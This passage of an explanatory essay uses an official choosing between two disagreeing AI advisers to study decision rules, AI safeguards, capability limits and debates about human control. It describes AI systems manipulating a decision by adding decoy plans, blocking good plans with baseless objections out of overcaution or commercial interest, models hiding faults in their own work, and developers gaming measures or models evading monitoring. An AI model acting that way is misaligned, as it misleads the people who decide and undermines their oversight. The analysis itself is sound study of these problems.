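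She should also decide in advance when to stop testing, because a system trying to block the plan can always ask for another trial. A second trial is worth another 37 if the first was inconclusive because of chance, such as a storm. But if three years are too short to show the effect, a second trial of the same length will waste another 5.

### When the probability is unknown

The official might not be able to defend 70 percent or any other figure. If she thinks 60 and 80 percent are equally plausible, she can average them and proceed as before. But if she has no basis for weighting the possibilities, she needs a rule that works without probabilities.

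One such rule is *minimax regret*. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best choice she could have made had she known the truth. She works out each option's largest possible regret and picks the option where this is smallest.

| Option | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Hold off | 100 | 0 | 100 |
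| Run the trial first | 45 | 5 | 45 |

Minimax regret favors the trial, or holding off if no trial is possible. It would favor the same choices even if she were 99 percent sure of A, when adopting the plan would be worth 95 on average. The rule ignores probabilities, which is useful when she has none but wastes any evidence she does have.

The rule also lets a system change her choice by adding a plan she will never adopt. Suppose no trial is possible, and A suggests a plan to treat the whole ocean, which would gain 450 if A is right and lose 1,000 if B is right. The largest regret from holding off is now 450, because she might miss that larger gain. The original plan's largest regret is still 400, and the new plan's is 1,000. She therefore switches from holding off to the original plan, although she has learned nothing new about either.

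Keeping the status quo unless someone proves a change is safe is simpler and harder to manipulate in this way. But the decision then depends on what earlier governments did. If one had already started spreading the minerals, the same official with the same evidence would keep spreading them. The status quo may also be getting worse, since untreated water would keep warming.

### When one system can block a plan

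The official could instead adopt a plan only if both systems approve it. Suppose each system approves 90 percent of sound plans and 20 percent of harmful ones, that their errors are independent, and that 70 percent of plans are sound. With the same stakes as before, following one system is worth 39 per plan on average. Requiring both to approve cuts the share of harmful plans that get through from 20 percent to 4, and the share of sound plans from 90 percent to 81. The average rises to about 52.

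The result soon gets worse as she adds more systems. If ten have to approve, only 35 percent of sound plans get through, and the average falls to about 24, less than she would get by following a single system.

In the ocean case the systems already disagree, so this rule gives B a veto. B might use it because the plan is dangerous, because its training made it too cautious, or because its developer sells a competing way to remove carbon. A false objection can block a good plan even without a formal veto. Suppose the official starts out 90 percent confident in A, which makes the plan worth 50. B then raises a baseless worry about the metal, and her confidence drops to 75 percent. She still thinks B is probably wrong, but the plan is now worth −25 and she rejects it. When the possible loss is four times the gain, B can block the plan by keeping her doubt above 20 percent.

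She can make false objections harder to sustain by asking B to name a measurement that would prove its objection wrong, then dropping the objection if the result favors A. She could also allow each system only a few vetoes a year, so that using one on a weak objection leaves fewer for serious ones. Both measures have drawbacks. As the physics debates showed, an honest system can know that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error, and a rule that requires a specific test would dismiss its objection. She might let such an objection delay the plan long enough for a trial but not block it permanently.

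### AI systems built to hold back

Some researchers want to build this kind of caution into the AI system itself. In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described an idealized agent that ranks many models of the world by probability. It keeps the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, then takes the action whose worst result under any of those models is best. It can also hand the decision to a human mentor.

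Suppose such an agent has four models of the ocean, with probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent, and only the last two predict a collapse. If it has to cover 75 percent of the probability, it considers only the first two and spreads the minerals. If it has to cover 90 percent, it also considers the third and holds back or asks its mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved, under certain assumptions about the models, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably not cause any unprecedented kind of event. In the long run, it also does at least about as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often.

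The proof concerns an agent that would require too much computation for anyone to build exactly. A more immediate problem for the official is that she would be the mentor. She consulted the systems because she couldn't decide about the minerals, and a cautious agent would hand the question back to her.

Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a separate safeguard in 2024. An AI system estimates the risk of each proposed action and blocks those above a limit. To find a theory that is both plausible and alarming, it multiplies each theory's probability by the risk of harm the theory predicts. It then uses the risk predicted by the theory with the highest product, rather than the average across all theories. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90 percent and predicts a 1 percent risk that a plan will cause a collapse, while another has a probability of 10 percent and predicts a 60 percent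 risk. The average risk is 6.9 percent, which a limit of 10 percent would allow. But the products are 0.009 and 0.06, so the safeguard uses the second theory's 60 percent and blocks the plan.

Bengio and colleagues proved that, with enough independent data, the risk under the theory chosen this way is at least as high as the true risk, but the official has no such data about the ocean. Like a veto, the safeguard could also let B block a good plan by inventing a frightening theory that the risk estimator can't rule out. Someone must still choose the limit, define what counts as harm and decide whether to trust the estimator.

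### Who decides when people cannot follow the dispute

Even a perfectly reliable adviser wouldn't automatically have the right to decide. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz uses "handoverism" to mean planning to let AI systems take charge, and quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denying at length that he favors it. Amodei argues that people should not give up self-government even if autocrats made faster or better decisions, and that the same applies to government by AI. He distinguishes this from letting AI carry out particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Running the ocean model is such a task, but deciding whether a country should risk its fisheries is much closer to governing.

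One way for people to keep making such decisions is to stop AI from getting too far ahead of them. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 limiting how much smarter than people AI becomes. They think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman leave society to decide how far AI should eventually exceed human intelligence.

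Setting a limit requires a measure, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed *perplexity* in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Developers usually track its logarithm, called the loss. On OpenAI's main test set, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. Pachocki argues that new abilities tend to emerge as the loss falls, though nobody can predict which ones.

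He also acknowledges weaknesses, listed in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*: companies use different test data, the number doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it misses improvements made after the first stage of training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his own company's loss figures, but he argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores on a general index of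 capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on loss alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. According to IT之家, he would rather combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

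The official needs to know whether she can still tell when a system is wrong about fish, and neither loss nor a capability score measures that. Judges generally do worse as the gap in ability grows, but how large a gap is tolerable depends on the task and on the help the judge has. Testing whether people catch planted errors in ocean forecasts would be a more direct measure. Even a good limit on future systems would do nothing about A and B, which are already beyond her ability to check. She could apply the same principle by refusing any plan that depends on a step nobody can check, though she would lose some good plans.

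Jan Leike and Joe Carlsmith put more hope in building an AI system that people can trust to do the checking. According to Transformer, Leike doesn't think anyone is ready to align systems smarter than people. He thinks it is much easier to build a system that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust to do it more than they trust themselves. That system could then help align its more capable successors. The official's equivalent would be a third system about as capable as a good marine biologist. People could check samples of its work, and it could make the thousands of small judgments that some debate protocols require.

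That trust is hard to establish. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, told Transformer that good behavior in a chatbot's limited role is very little evidence of how a more capable system will behave when it works independently. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, pointed out that training can discourage a model from reporting faults in its own work, because it loses reward for reporting them. Such a model might overrate its own reliability, and its successors could inherit that tendency. A checker as capable as a marine biologist might also still be far less capable than A.

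Trusting a system to evaluate proposals also doesn't require letting it choose between them. According to Mowshowitz, Leike himself rejects handing decisions over to AI. The official could treat the third system's verdict as strong evidence and still make the decision herself. But if she always followed the verdict because she could never find a reason not to, the system would in effect be making the decisions.

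Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people should not build such systems. In a 2025 book, they argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and called for an international halt. They reject the plan to have AI solve the alignment problem, because a system capable enough to solve it would already be too dangerous to trust, and people couldn't tell a good solution from a bad one. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion because every other plan he knows of either amounts to a handover or seems at least as bad.

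A halt would give up the benefits of more capable systems, perhaps including better ways to remove carbon, and governments would have to enforce it on one another. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on the official's formula: the larger the possible loss, the closer to certainty people must be before going ahead. If everyone could die, even a small doubt justifies waiting. But as with the ocean, the value of waiting also depends on what people can learn in the meantime. Supporters of automated alignment research hope to learn by working with systems about as capable as themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think that no amount of experience with weaker systems will make the first attempt at a superintelligence safe, and that if it failed, nobody would survive to try again.
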